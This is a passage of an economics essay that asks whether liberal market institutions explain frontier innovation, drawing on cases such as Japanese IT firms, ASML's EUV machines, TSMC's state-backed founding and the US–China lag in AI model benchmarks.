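Japan is a better test than the Soviet Union because it was a rich democracy with private companies. By 1980 its autoworkers were 17 percent more productive than American ones, according to Frey, and about two-thirds of Japanese research and development went toward improving production processes. Frey blames Japan's later stall partly on *keiretsu*, groups of companies with lasting ties, which favored refinement over new products.

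*Going Soft* (Arora, Branstetter and Drev 2013) compared large American and Japanese information technology companies between 1983 and 2004. At first, the Japanese companies got about 70 percent more patents than the American ones from the same amount of research spending, but by 2000–04 they got 20 percent fewer. They lost ground in computer hardware and semiconductors, where inventions had come to depend heavily on software. In electronics, where software mattered least, they caught up with the Americans.

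This pattern makes several explanations less likely. A strong yen or the collapse of Japanese share prices around 1990 should have hurt electronics too. Venture capital doesn't seem to explain it either, because Arora and colleagues got similar results when they excluded American companies that went public after Netscape, whose listing started the venture-funded internet boom.

Some researchers favor a simpler explanation, that Japan had too few software engineers. In 1995 about 68 percent more people entered the information technology workforce in the United States than in Japan. By 2001 nearly three times as many did, largely because the United States admitted foreign workers on temporary visas.

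Japanese companies' laboratories in the United States did plenty of software research. Software made up 24 percent of their patents, compared with 6 percent of the same companies' patents in Japan and about 17 percent of American companies' patents in the United States. If Japanese managers had failed to see the importance of software, these laboratories should have neglected it too. The companies had the same owners and the same *keiretsu* ties in both countries, but in the United States they could hire the people they needed for software research.

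Despite this evidence, Japan's institutions may still have been partly responsible. Long careers with one employer may have discouraged engineers from retraining, and companies may have sent their software projects to America. The study also leaves out packaged-software companies such as Microsoft, because Japan had very few large ones to compare them with. Japan may have been especially bad at creating such companies, and we can't learn why from a study of established hardware makers.

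### Cartels, social insurance and strong unions

Germany's markets before 1914 were more than lightly constrained. Between 1883 and 1889 it introduced compulsory health, accident and old-age insurance. In 1897 its highest court ruled that cartel agreements were enforceable contracts, seven years after the United States outlawed them. Yet by 1914 German companies made more than 80 percent of the world's synthetic dyes. In 1913 the chemical company BASF opened the first plant to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, a process that fertilizer producers still use. Soskice treats the United States as the driver of this wave of technology but says that Germany also played a main role, including in the underlying science.

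Social insurance and legal cartels did not keep Germany from reaching the technological frontier. They may not have helped either, since Germany also had excellent universities and a well-designed patent law. The case provides little evidence about democracy or workers' power, because Prussia, the largest German state, gave more voting weight to people who paid more tax, and unions were weak in heavy industry.

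Nordic telecommunications is a better test of whether countries with strong unions fall behind. In the 1990s about four-fifths of Swedish and Finnish workers belonged to unions. From 1981 the public telephone authorities of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden built a common mobile network and let any manufacturer make equipment for it. This gave Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland a large home market early on. Both companies then did well with GSM, the European digital standard, and by 1998 Nokia was the world's largest maker of mobile phones.

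Competition also played a part. A private challenger to Finland's state operator opened the first commercial GSM network in 1991, using Nokia equipment. Common standards matter more for telephones than for AI, because a phone is useless without a compatible network. The case is also poor evidence for dispersed ownership, since two Swedish financial groups controlled Ericsson through shares with extra votes.

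Nokia lost its lead after 2007, when Apple and Google turned the phone into a computer whose value lay mostly in its software. Like the Japanese companies, Nokia was strong in hardware and struggled with this change. BlackBerry of Canada and Motorola of the United States, both from liberal economies, lost their positions at about the same time, so the common problem may have been success with the previous kind of phone rather than a weakness of coordinated economies in software. Such a weakness would matter for AI, which is also software.

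### Public money in American computing

In the 1950s the US Air Force paid IBM to build the computers for a continental air-defense system. In 1962 the government bought practically all the integrated circuits that American companies produced, mainly for missiles and spacecraft. The internet, which DARPA helped create, also began with military money.

Taxpayers therefore bore much of the early risk that, according to the claim, private investors take. Soskice argues that presidents could get Congress to pay for such programs as a response to the Soviet threat, but that they find it much harder to fund research that visibly benefits a few successful cities.

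The Soviet military also spent heavily on electronics, so public money wasn't enough by itself. American agencies bought from competing private companies, which could then sell to civilian customers. Frey adds that antitrust pressure led IBM to sell its software separately from its machines, which gave independent software companies a market. The American case combines public funding with private ownership and government limits on the largest companies.

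### The machines that print advanced chips

All of the most advanced AI chips depend on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Chipmakers use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. In an EUV machine, lasers hit 50,000 tiny drops of tin every second, turning them into a hot gas that gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to direct it with nearly perfect mirrors in a vacuum.

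Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reports that ASML's planned supply will not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028. According to trend's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026), ASML is Europe's most valuable listed company. Its sales grew by more than half to €11.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

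Extreme ultraviolet lithography took about 30 years to develop, and much of the early work took place outside Europe. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) attributes the idea of using it to make chips to Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT. When Kinoshita presented his results in 1986, the audience hardly believed them. That year, researchers at Bell Labs asked the US government for support, and reviewers harshly rejected the idea.

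American government laboratories took up extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and DARPA spent about $1 billion on various kinds of advanced lithography between 1991 and 2005. When the US Department of Energy stopped funding its EUV program in the 1990s, Intel organized a group of chipmakers, the EUV LLC, which committed $250 million to keep the government laboratories working on it. *EUV LLC*, a history of the consortium, concludes that American EUV research would otherwise have stopped around 1997.

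This history partly supports the claim. Intel dominated the market for personal-computer processors, and its profits paid for EUV research during the slump after 2001, when most rivals were cutting back. A company facing fierce competition might not have been able to afford this. But Intel was also rescuing a program that the government had started and no company had been willing to fund alone.

Europeans began working to turn the science into a product only in the late 1990s, according to ASML's *Making EUV*. ASML led a research partnership with the German optics company Zeiss and the British company Oxford Instruments, which the European Commission helped fund. Public research institutes in the Netherlands and Germany supplied expertise in plasma physics, lasers and measurement. TNO's *A partnership built on the dream of EUV success* (2023) describes one of these institutes, which helped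 design and build ASML's first prototypes.

ASML also joined the American consortium in 1999, over objections from some US officials. In return, it promised to build a factory in the United States and to buy 55 percent of the components for its EUV machines from American suppliers. The US government would not allow ASML's Japanese rivals the same access. In 2001, ASML bought the last American maker of lithography machines.

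By 2012 ASML was short of cash, and the machines still did not work well enough for mass production. Its three biggest customers then paid for more research and bought shares in the company, with Intel committing $4 billion and Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC $1 billion each. The German company Trumpf supplied the powerful laser that hits the tin. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* credits Trumpf's alliance with ASML and Zeiss for solving the major technical problems. The first products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019.

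Hall and Soskice would expect patient suppliers and customers in a coordinated market economy to share the risk of a long project, but not to produce the world's most advanced production machine in a fast-moving industry that they associated with liberal economies. EUV fits their theory better if it is described as 30 years of incremental improvement, but then the difference between radical and incremental innovation barely helps predict who reaches the frontier.

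The three European companies have different kinds of owners. Investors around the world own ASML, a foundation owns Zeiss, and a family owns Trumpf. Employees have a formal role in governing at least two of them. ASML's works council has a strong right to recommend a third of the supervisory board, and employee representatives fill half the seats on Zeiss's board. These arrangements didn't prevent the companies from making long-term and very risky investments, though they may not have helped.

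Hayek's remark only partly fits ASML, because Europe and the United States have each borrowed from the other. American research was indispensable to ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, and VerWey calls the machine "Dutch in name only" because ASML makes only about 15 percent of it and buys the rest from suppliers in many countries. But no American company makes the machine, even though American laboratories had a head start and more money. The most advanced American AI developers now depend on chips made with it.

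### The factory that state money started

A foundry is a factory that makes chips designed by other companies. TSMC, the largest, makes Nvidia's AI chips. It held 72.5 percent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research firm TrendForce (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). TSMC puts its 2025 share at 40 percent under a broader definition of the market that includes packaging, testing and companies that make their own chips. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that TSMC's revenue in dollars was on course to grow 44 percent in 2026 and that the company was using its bargaining power more openly.

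Taiwan's government spent more than a decade preparing for a domestic chip industry. It founded a public research institute, ITRI, in 1973. According to National Taiwan University, ITRI acquired technology from the American company RCA and sent engineers abroad for training. The government later recruited Morris Chang from the American chip industry to run the institute, and Chang proposed a company that would only manufacture chips.

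Private investors were reluctant. The chip industry was in a slump, and nobody had shown that a company without its own products could survive. Texas Instruments and Intel declined to invest, according to AnySilicon. Caixin Global's *How Morris Chang Built TSMC Into a Chipmaking Colossus* (2026) says that the government put up 48.3 percent of the money and the Dutch company Philips 27.6 percent. Most of the rest came from Taiwanese companies that the government pressed to invest, according to TechInsights. Philips also provided technology, and production began in a plant leased from ITRI, using ITRI's processes.

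TSMC is therefore a clear case of public money paying for something that private investors had turned down. The state hired an experienced executive rather than managing the company as a Soviet ministry would have, and TSMC had to win foreign customers from the start. According to TSMC, the government's development fund still owned 6.38 percent of the company's shares in 2025 and has a representative on the board.

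American experience is a rival explanation for TSMC's success. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral history of Morris Chang* (2007), Chang describes 25 years at Texas Instruments, including six in charge of its semiconductor business. The company also paid his full salary while he earned a doctorate at Stanford. American companies became TSMC's main customers, and North America still provided 75 percent of its revenue in 2025. Taiwan might have spent the same money and failed if it had lacked either Chang's experience or American customers.

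TSMC's founding shows only that a state can supply risk capital. It is not evidence for democracy or strong unions, because Taiwan was still under martial law when the company started in early 1987, and the government tightly restricted strikes.

### How many similar efforts failed

ASML and TSMC are famous because they succeeded. A list of famous companies leaves out the failures, so we can't use it to judge how often public money or close coordination works.

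Japan's Fifth Generation project is the best-known failure in AI itself. In 1982 the Japanese trade ministry brought the country's main computer makers together to build machines that would reason by applying logical rules on many processors at once. The project spent about $400 million over ten years. Its prototypes worked, but ordinary computers had become fast and cheap enough that hardly anyone wanted the specialized ones. The ministry's overall record was mixed, however. It had also organized a chip research program from 1976 to 1980, after which Japanese companies came to dominate the market for memory chips.

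State direction may not be why the Fifth Generation failed. Symbolics, a privately funded American company, also sold specialized computers for AI, and cheap general-purpose machines ruined it too. The important difference is that the United States had many other computer companies pursuing other ideas, whereas Japan had committed its leading ones to a single project.

EUV allows a closer comparison, because three regions attempted it at the same time:

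| Region | Main funding from the late 1990s | Makers of lithography machines | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chipmakers, led by Intel | Silicon Valley Group | ASML bought its lithography business in 2001 |
| Europe | Companies and the European Commission | ASML | First production machine in 2013 |
| Japan | Companies and the Japanese government | Canon, Nikon | Canon gave up in 2009, Nikon in 2011 |

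Europe and Japan both had public funding and close ties between companies, so these can't explain why ASML succeeded and its Japanese rivals did not. Access to the American laboratories and the choice of technology are better explanations. Canon and Nikon had also invested in alternatives to EUV that failed. VerWey notes that in 1997 an industry task force ranked EUV only fourth among the candidates to replace existing lithography. Private companies also made expensive mistakes. IBM, for example, abandoned a rival method after years of work.

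Such programs can be a good investment even if most of them fail. Suppose each costs $1 billion and a success is worth $30 billion. If 3 out of 60 succeed, the country spends $60 billion and gets back $90 billion. If 3 out of 120 succeed, it spends $120 billion to get back the same $90 billion. The three successes would look equally impressive in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to list programs when they start, before their outcomes are known, and compare them with private projects of similar size and risk.

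The examples used to support founder control are also selective. Its admirers mention Google and Facebook more often than Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder held nearly all the votes and raised hundreds of millions of dollars for a technology that did not work.

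## Which countries build frontier AI

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the best public AI models as of December 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge into a score out of 100. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, gives the ranking for December 8. The three companies held the first ten places. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47.

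The research organization Epoch AI has a longer record, because its Epoch Capabilities Index scores models from different years on a single scale. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of this index from 2023 until late 2025 came from the United States. An update with data from September 1, 2026, shows the same result. It separates reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, from simpler ones, and lists 23 models that set a record for their type. OpenAI made 14 of the 23, Google five and Anthropic four. Epoch AI classifies Google DeepMind's models as both American and British, so Britain shares credit for Google's five.

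### How to measure a lag

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two kinds of capability lag between a leader and a follower. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's current best. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to match the leader's current best model. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady rate.

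Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026, shows how to calculate the backward-looking lag. It scores 157.3 on Epoch AI's index. The American record was 156.2 from February 5 and 158.6 from March 5, so Kimi K3 was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. Another method is to fit a straight line through the record-setting models. The frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the line stood at 163.4 when Kimi K3 appeared, which gives

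$$T=\frac{163.4-157.3}{14}\approx 0.44\text{ years}$$

or a little over five months. The uncertainty in the score matters more than the choice between these methods. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of anywhere from about four to seven months.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind the frontier since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The lag seems longer when projected forward. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend and estimated that China would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026, around March 2027, a lag of 11 months with a range of about nine to 14. This estimate is less reliable than Epoch AI's because it depends on a forecast and on an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

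### Why the measures disagree

The smallest estimate of the American lead comes from user votes. In the Arena leaderboard, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses, people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The models then receive ratings like those of chess players. Caixin Global (2026) reports from the same index that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent. The leader's rating in March was 1,503, so this is a difference of about 40 points. A model with $d$ more points than another should win a share of votes equal to

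$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

which is 56 percent when $d=40$. The percentage gap in ratings has no real meaning, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the models would win exactly as often as before but the gap would be 8 percent. Votes also say little about difficult work, since most everyday questions are easy for both models.

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, uses a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\delta$, and assumes that the chance of success is

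$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the test results. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. But both scored 96 percent on one mathematics contest, which left almost no room for improvement. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44 percent.

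Two models released in 2026 show how much the choice of tests matters:

| Model | Basis of the estimate | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | Tests reported by DeepSeek | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | CAISI's tests | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | Epoch AI's index | 9 months |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Artificial Analysis's index | 1.5 months |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Epoch AI's index | 5 months |

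Although CAISI is an American agency and might want to find an American lead, it committed to its tests before it saw the results, and Epoch AI's index gives a similar lag for the same model. DeepSeek, by contrast, chose which results to publish. Developers can also train on questions similar to those in public tests, which raises a model's score more than it improves the model's ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

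Artificial Analysis changed its tests in October 2026, adding more private questions and harder tasks. This increased the best American model's lead over Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro from 3 points to 12, although neither model had changed. By December 8 the gap between the two countries' best models had grown to 18 points on the new tests, because the best American score rose from 58 to 65 while the best Chinese score rose from 46 to 47. Huxiu contrasts this with a gap of 4 points in January, but most of the increase came from the change in tests.

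A larger gap in points does not necessarily mean a longer lag. If the leader kept gaining seven points in little more than a month, 18 points would represent only three or four months of progress. That pace is probably exceptional, so the lag is likely longer than that.

Results also vary by task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best public American models at designing web pages. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a joint government test in which Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

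Reports from the second half of 2026 seem to contradict each other. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent in October. In late November, however, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Four to nine months is a reasonable range for China's lag in late 2026.

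These figures all compare public models. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview at least six weeks before its launch, according to scaling01, so the lag behind American companies' internal models could be longer. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but much less is known about them.

### Where the other countries stand

The table below groups countries by Hall and Soskice's categories. It covers independent developers in Epoch AI's September data and shows how far each lagged when its model came out.

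| Type of economy | Country | Best model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Liberal | United States | Claude Fable 5 | None |
| Liberal | Britain | None since 2023 | – |
| Liberal | Canada, Australia, Ireland, New Zealand | None | – |
| Coordinated | Germany, Japan, Nordic countries | None | – |
| Ambiguous | France | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 16 months |
| Not classified | China | Kimi K3 | 5 months |
| Not classified | South Korea | None | – |

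France's Mistral is the only European Union developer on the list with a recent model. Mistral Medium 3.5, from April 2026, scored 142.5, about the same as OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. Even at the favorable end of Epoch AI's margin of error, it was more than a year behind.

The countries without an entry also have AI developers. Canada's Cohere sells models to businesses, and Japan's NTT and SoftBank train models mainly for use in Japanese. In 2025 the South Korean government chose five teams to compete to build a national model. Germany's best-known developer, Aleph Alpha, shifted in 2024 from building large general-purpose models to helping companies and governments use AI. Epoch AI can include a model only if enough test results exist, so absence from its list does not prove that a model is weak, though testers would be unlikely to overlook one close to the frontier.

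Only one of the six liberal economies, the United States, has an independent developer at the frontier, and none of the ten coordinated economies does. This is weak evidence for liberal institutions. If the leader were picked at random from these 16 countries, it would be a liberal economy 37.5 percent of the time. If each country's chance were proportional to its economic output, the United States would be picked a little more than half the time. As in the patent data, the apparent advantage of liberal economies comes from the United States.

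### Money and computing power

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to AI Index figures reported by Caixin Global. That is more than half the total the Council of Economic Advisers counted for the previous 12 years. Europe is far behind in funding. In September 2025, Mistral raised €1.7 billion, a very large sum for a European startup, while Anthropic raised $13 billion.

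However, investment is partly a result of success. A company with one of the best models attracts customers and investors, and can then pay for a better model. We therefore can't tell from the figures how much of America's lead came from easier access to capital, and how much capital came because America was already ahead.

Compute is even more concentrated. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the EU less than 5 percent. Google alone held about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centers appear to have less combined capacity than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known large AI clusters in operation.

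Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute much of the difference to speed. They built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data center and found that a one-year delay cuts about $550 million from its lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the American electricity price would cost less than that delay. A typical project takes about 22 months from approval until its chips are running in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

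These differences come largely from power grids and permits, and they don't follow the division between liberal and coordinated economies. In the financial model, the best places to build are the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy with large state-owned companies, and the United States. Finland, which has strong unions, and Canada come next. Building data centers quickly isn't enough to reach the frontier. The best Emirati model in Epoch AI's data, Falcon-180B from September 2023, scored 14 points lower than GPT-4 had six months earlier.

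China has a large economy but limited access to the best chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reports that American export controls keep China's total AI computing power substantially below that of the United States, and that leading Chinese developers describe this as a central constraint. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek by the end of 2026. Chinese developers lag by months despite this difference, which suggests that a follower needs much less computing power than a leader, perhaps because the follower already knows which methods work.

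### Home markets and people

A country's size matters because training a model costs the same however many people use it. A $10 billion model would cost about $29 per resident in the United States and about $1,900 per resident in New Zealand. New Zealand could in principle recover the money by selling abroad, but its investors would first have to risk a much larger share of their country's wealth than American investors would.

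Rhodium Group argues that no single Western market, including the United States, can match China's combination of domestic demand and manufacturing capacity. Market size is therefore a poor explanation for the American lead over China, though it remains a good one for the lead over Britain or Australia.

The United States also recruits many of its AI researchers from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among those working in the United States, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. "Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all frontier models, had eight authors, six of whom were born outside the United States.

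A country can pay to train excellent researchers and still lose them, as Canada did. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto built the image-recognition system that started the current wave of AI. Google bought their small company the following year, and one of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later helped found OpenAI.

### What DeepMind's sale shows

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about £400 million, according to press reports. American investors had already provided part of DeepMind's early funding.

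Judging by its later accounts, DeepMind would probably have struggled to stay independent even if European investors had been bolder. In 2018 alone it lost about £470 million, more than Google had paid for the whole company. To do the same work without Google, it would have had to raise several times its sale price over the following years, with little revenue to show investors. Google could fund the work from its advertising profits.

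In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and the combined group makes the Gemini models. Much of the research still takes place in London, under DeepMind's British co-founder Demis Hassabis. Britain has therefore kept many of the skills and jobs but not control of the company or most of its profits.

Liberal economies make takeovers easy, which helps their companies acquire new technology but can also move control of a frontier company from a smaller liberal economy to the largest, the United States. Coordinated economies also lose companies through takeovers. In 2024 the American chip company AMD bought Finland's Silo AI, which had trained models for the Nordic languages, for $665 million. A law that took effect in 2022 lets the British government block foreign purchases of AI companies on national security grounds, but blocking DeepMind's sale to Google would not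 have funded its research.

### Liberal institutions or size

Europe provides the best argument that liberal institutions matter. The EU's economy is about two-thirds the size of the American one, but it received about a ninth as much AI investment between 2013 and 2024 and has less than a fifteenth as much compute. Economic size alone doesn't explain a gap this large. The EU's divided market explains part of it, but an AI company can sell the same model in many countries, so there are probably other causes too.

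In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, a competitor that now leads the ranking. They could do this because investors were willing to finance a new company in an expensive field and because California does not enforce noncompete clauses. In Germany, by contrast, an employer can keep a former employee from working for a competitor for up to two years by paying at least half of the person's previous salary.

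This argument supports plentiful risk capital and workers' freedom to change employers, but not concentrated ownership or workers with little power. Germany, for example, could ban noncompete clauses without changing its rules on layoffs or employee seats on company boards.

Other liberal economies provide the first evidence that size and earlier dominance help explain which countries build frontier AI. Britain has flexible labor markets, excellent universities and a large financial sector, but no independent developer at the frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, notes that nearly all notable American models came from either venture-backed companies or big technology companies. Even the venture-backed companies relied on the big ones. By 2025 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic.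 Britain had no companies comparable to these investors, which had grown rich on software, online retail and cloud computing and also owned data centers that the new companies needed.

Soskice's account of American innovation supports the argument that liberal institutions helped create Microsoft, Amazon and Google, though it also credits federal research and a huge home market. But the advantage these companies now have doesn't depend on the rules that helped them grow. A country that copied American labor and financial law would still lack their data centers, profits and experienced staff.

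Neither economic size nor liberal institutions alone can explain the American lead. The EU is far behind the United States despite its large economy, as are Britain, Canada and Australia despite their liberal institutions. The lead probably required both, but with only one country at the frontier we can't measure how much each contributed. China, the closest follower, has a very large economy without liberal institutions.

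## China as a test of the claim

Chinese AI developers trail the United States by much less than French or Canadian ones do. China's best models lag by months, while the best French model was 16 months behind. Yet the Communist Party has governed China since 1949, and no court, legislature or rival party can overrule it. If frontier AI required liberal political institutions, Chinese developers should be further behind than French or Canadian ones.

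### Neither liberal nor coordinated

Hall and Soskice's two categories give the government a fairly small role, whereas China mixes features of both with a large role for the ruling party. Its technology companies raise venture capital, list on stock exchanges and compete fiercely, as American ones do. Its law lets employers enforce noncompete clauses for up to two years if they compensate the employee, much as German law does. But the state owns most of the large banks, many private companies have internal Party committees, and workers cannot form independent unions. *The Dynamics of Sino-Capitalism* (McNally 2015) describes a system in which state direction from above interacts with networks of entrepreneurs from below.

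In the regionally decentralized system that Xu describes, Beijing controls local officials' careers, so a mayor who wants a promotion has to outperform other mayors. Attracting a well-known AI company is one way to do so. This rivalry motivates millions of officials whom no leader could supervise directly. According to a profile of Xu by INET, an economics research institute, his theory predicts that regional competition will motivate officials effectively only for a transitional period. One reason may be that superiors can easily rank officials by economic growth but not by the quality of the research they fund.

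The Beijing-based AI developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has benefited from this competition among local governments. In March 2025 state-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put a total of at least 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million) into the company. Local rivalry also wastes money. Wuhan backed the chipmaker HSMC, which planned to spend about $20 billion and collapsed without producing any advanced chips.

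Private founders can become very rich, but their position depends on the Party's tolerance. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticized them. Economists usually expect the threat of expropriation to discourage people from starting ambitious companies. It evidently didn't discourage the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot, who started theirs in 2023, though we can't know how many other people it discouraged.

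### Who owns the developers

| Developer | Origin | Ownership and funding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Side project of a hedge fund | Controlled by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and initially funded by the hedge fund |
| Alibaba | Online retailer | Listed in New York and Hong Kong; a partnership of senior managers nominates most of the directors |
| Moonshot | Start-up founded in 2023 | Venture capital and technology companies; Alibaba held about 36 percent in 2024 |
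| Zhipu | Spun out of Tsinghua University in 2019 | Venture capital, technology companies and local state funds; listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 |
| MiniMax | Start-up founded in 2021 | Venture capital and technology companies; listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 |

Founders, managers and investors control these companies, much as in the United States. None belongs mainly to the state, its own employees or a public pension fund. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax while developing its own Qwen models, so Chinese developers are less independent of one another than their number suggests. Its role resembles that of Microsoft and Amazon, which financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

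### What the state supplies

*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes the Chinese state as playing a leading role in financing AI, buying AI systems and setting strategy. Projects often combine several of these functions. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) lists government, companies and universities as participants in Tencent's system for diagnosing diseases from medical images.

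Both works mostly describe applications such as face recognition and medical imaging. For language models, private money seems to matter more. In January 2025 the government set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan. A month later, Alibaba alone said it would spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, says investors' enthusiasm and falling costs are part of the reason for the move to very large models.

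The state also helps in less visible ways. Some cities give start-ups vouchers toward the cost of renting compute, and some provinces offer cheaper electricity to data centers that use Chinese chips. But the state also restricts developers. Since August 2023, many chatbots have had to pass a government security review, which covers political content, before being offered to the public.

### Many developers and open weights

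Gul contrasts three American companies at the frontier with dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models. Some of the Chinese companies are unexpected. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo model in 2025, and within a year the series accounted for almost a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and by the end of the month it was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter.

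Usage is a poor measure of capability, because customers with simple tasks often choose the cheapest model that can do them. Frequent changes of leader are a better sign that a field has several strong developers. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in early 2025, Zhipu and Moonshot made the most striking Chinese releases of mid-2026, and MiniMax had the best Chinese score in December. China can therefore keep up even if one or two of its developers make serious mistakes.

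Publishing a model's weights also reveals its design, which helps explain how so many companies can compete. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A rival that starts from a published design can skip many of those experiments, although the weights do not reveal the training data or everything the developer learned from its failures.

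Chinese developers build on one another's work. In January 2025 DeepSeek improved smaller models, including several from Alibaba, by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 reasoning model. Moonshot's Kimi K2 closely followed the design of DeepSeek V3, with a larger number of specialized subnetworks and other changes. In 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5 adopted a DeepSeek method that reduces the computation needed to process long texts by letting the model consider only the most relevant earlier passages.

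This is close to the decentralized search that Frey recommends, but the companies copy the same designs, so a dozen developers may amount to only a few independent attempts. They also split a limited supply of compute.

Open weights are also available to companies in other countries, including the United States, so they do not give China an exclusive advantage. Chinese developers do not release the weights of every model. Alibaba, for example, kept Qwen3-Max closed.

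### Police contracts and facial recognition

The best evidence that authoritarian rule can itself stimulate AI comes from facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies and matched them with nearly three million government contracts issued between 2013 and 2019. It also collected the software each company had registered with the government. Of these companies, 1,095 won at least one contract from the police or another security agency.

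Beraja and colleagues treated a security contract as politically motivated if local unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. They then compared a company's software output before and after its first such contract, allowing for fixed differences between companies and for changes that affected the whole industry. The companies that won these contracts were not pulling ahead of others beforehand. Two years after the contract, they had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent. The increase included software for both commercial customers and the government.

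Economically lively cities may have both more protests and more innovative companies, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the unrest that local weather would predict. Some weather makes protests more likely but has little to do with software. The results were similar. They also found that, in places that had just experienced unrest, security contracts had a larger effect than contracts from other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. Political connections and government revenue alone therefore don't seem to explain the effect.

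Companies with politically motivated contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. This is weaker evidence, because only about 1 percent of the companies that won such contracts exported between 2014 and 2021. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that companies without contracts suffered, but they could not test whether the boom in facial recognition drew money and talent away from other kinds of AI.

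The likely mechanism is access to data. A company that processes street video for the police can use the video, or an algorithm trained on it, to build a product for shops. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tested this by comparing security contracts from areas with many surveillance cameras to those from areas with few. Companies that won contracts in areas with many cameras produced about two more commercial products over three years.

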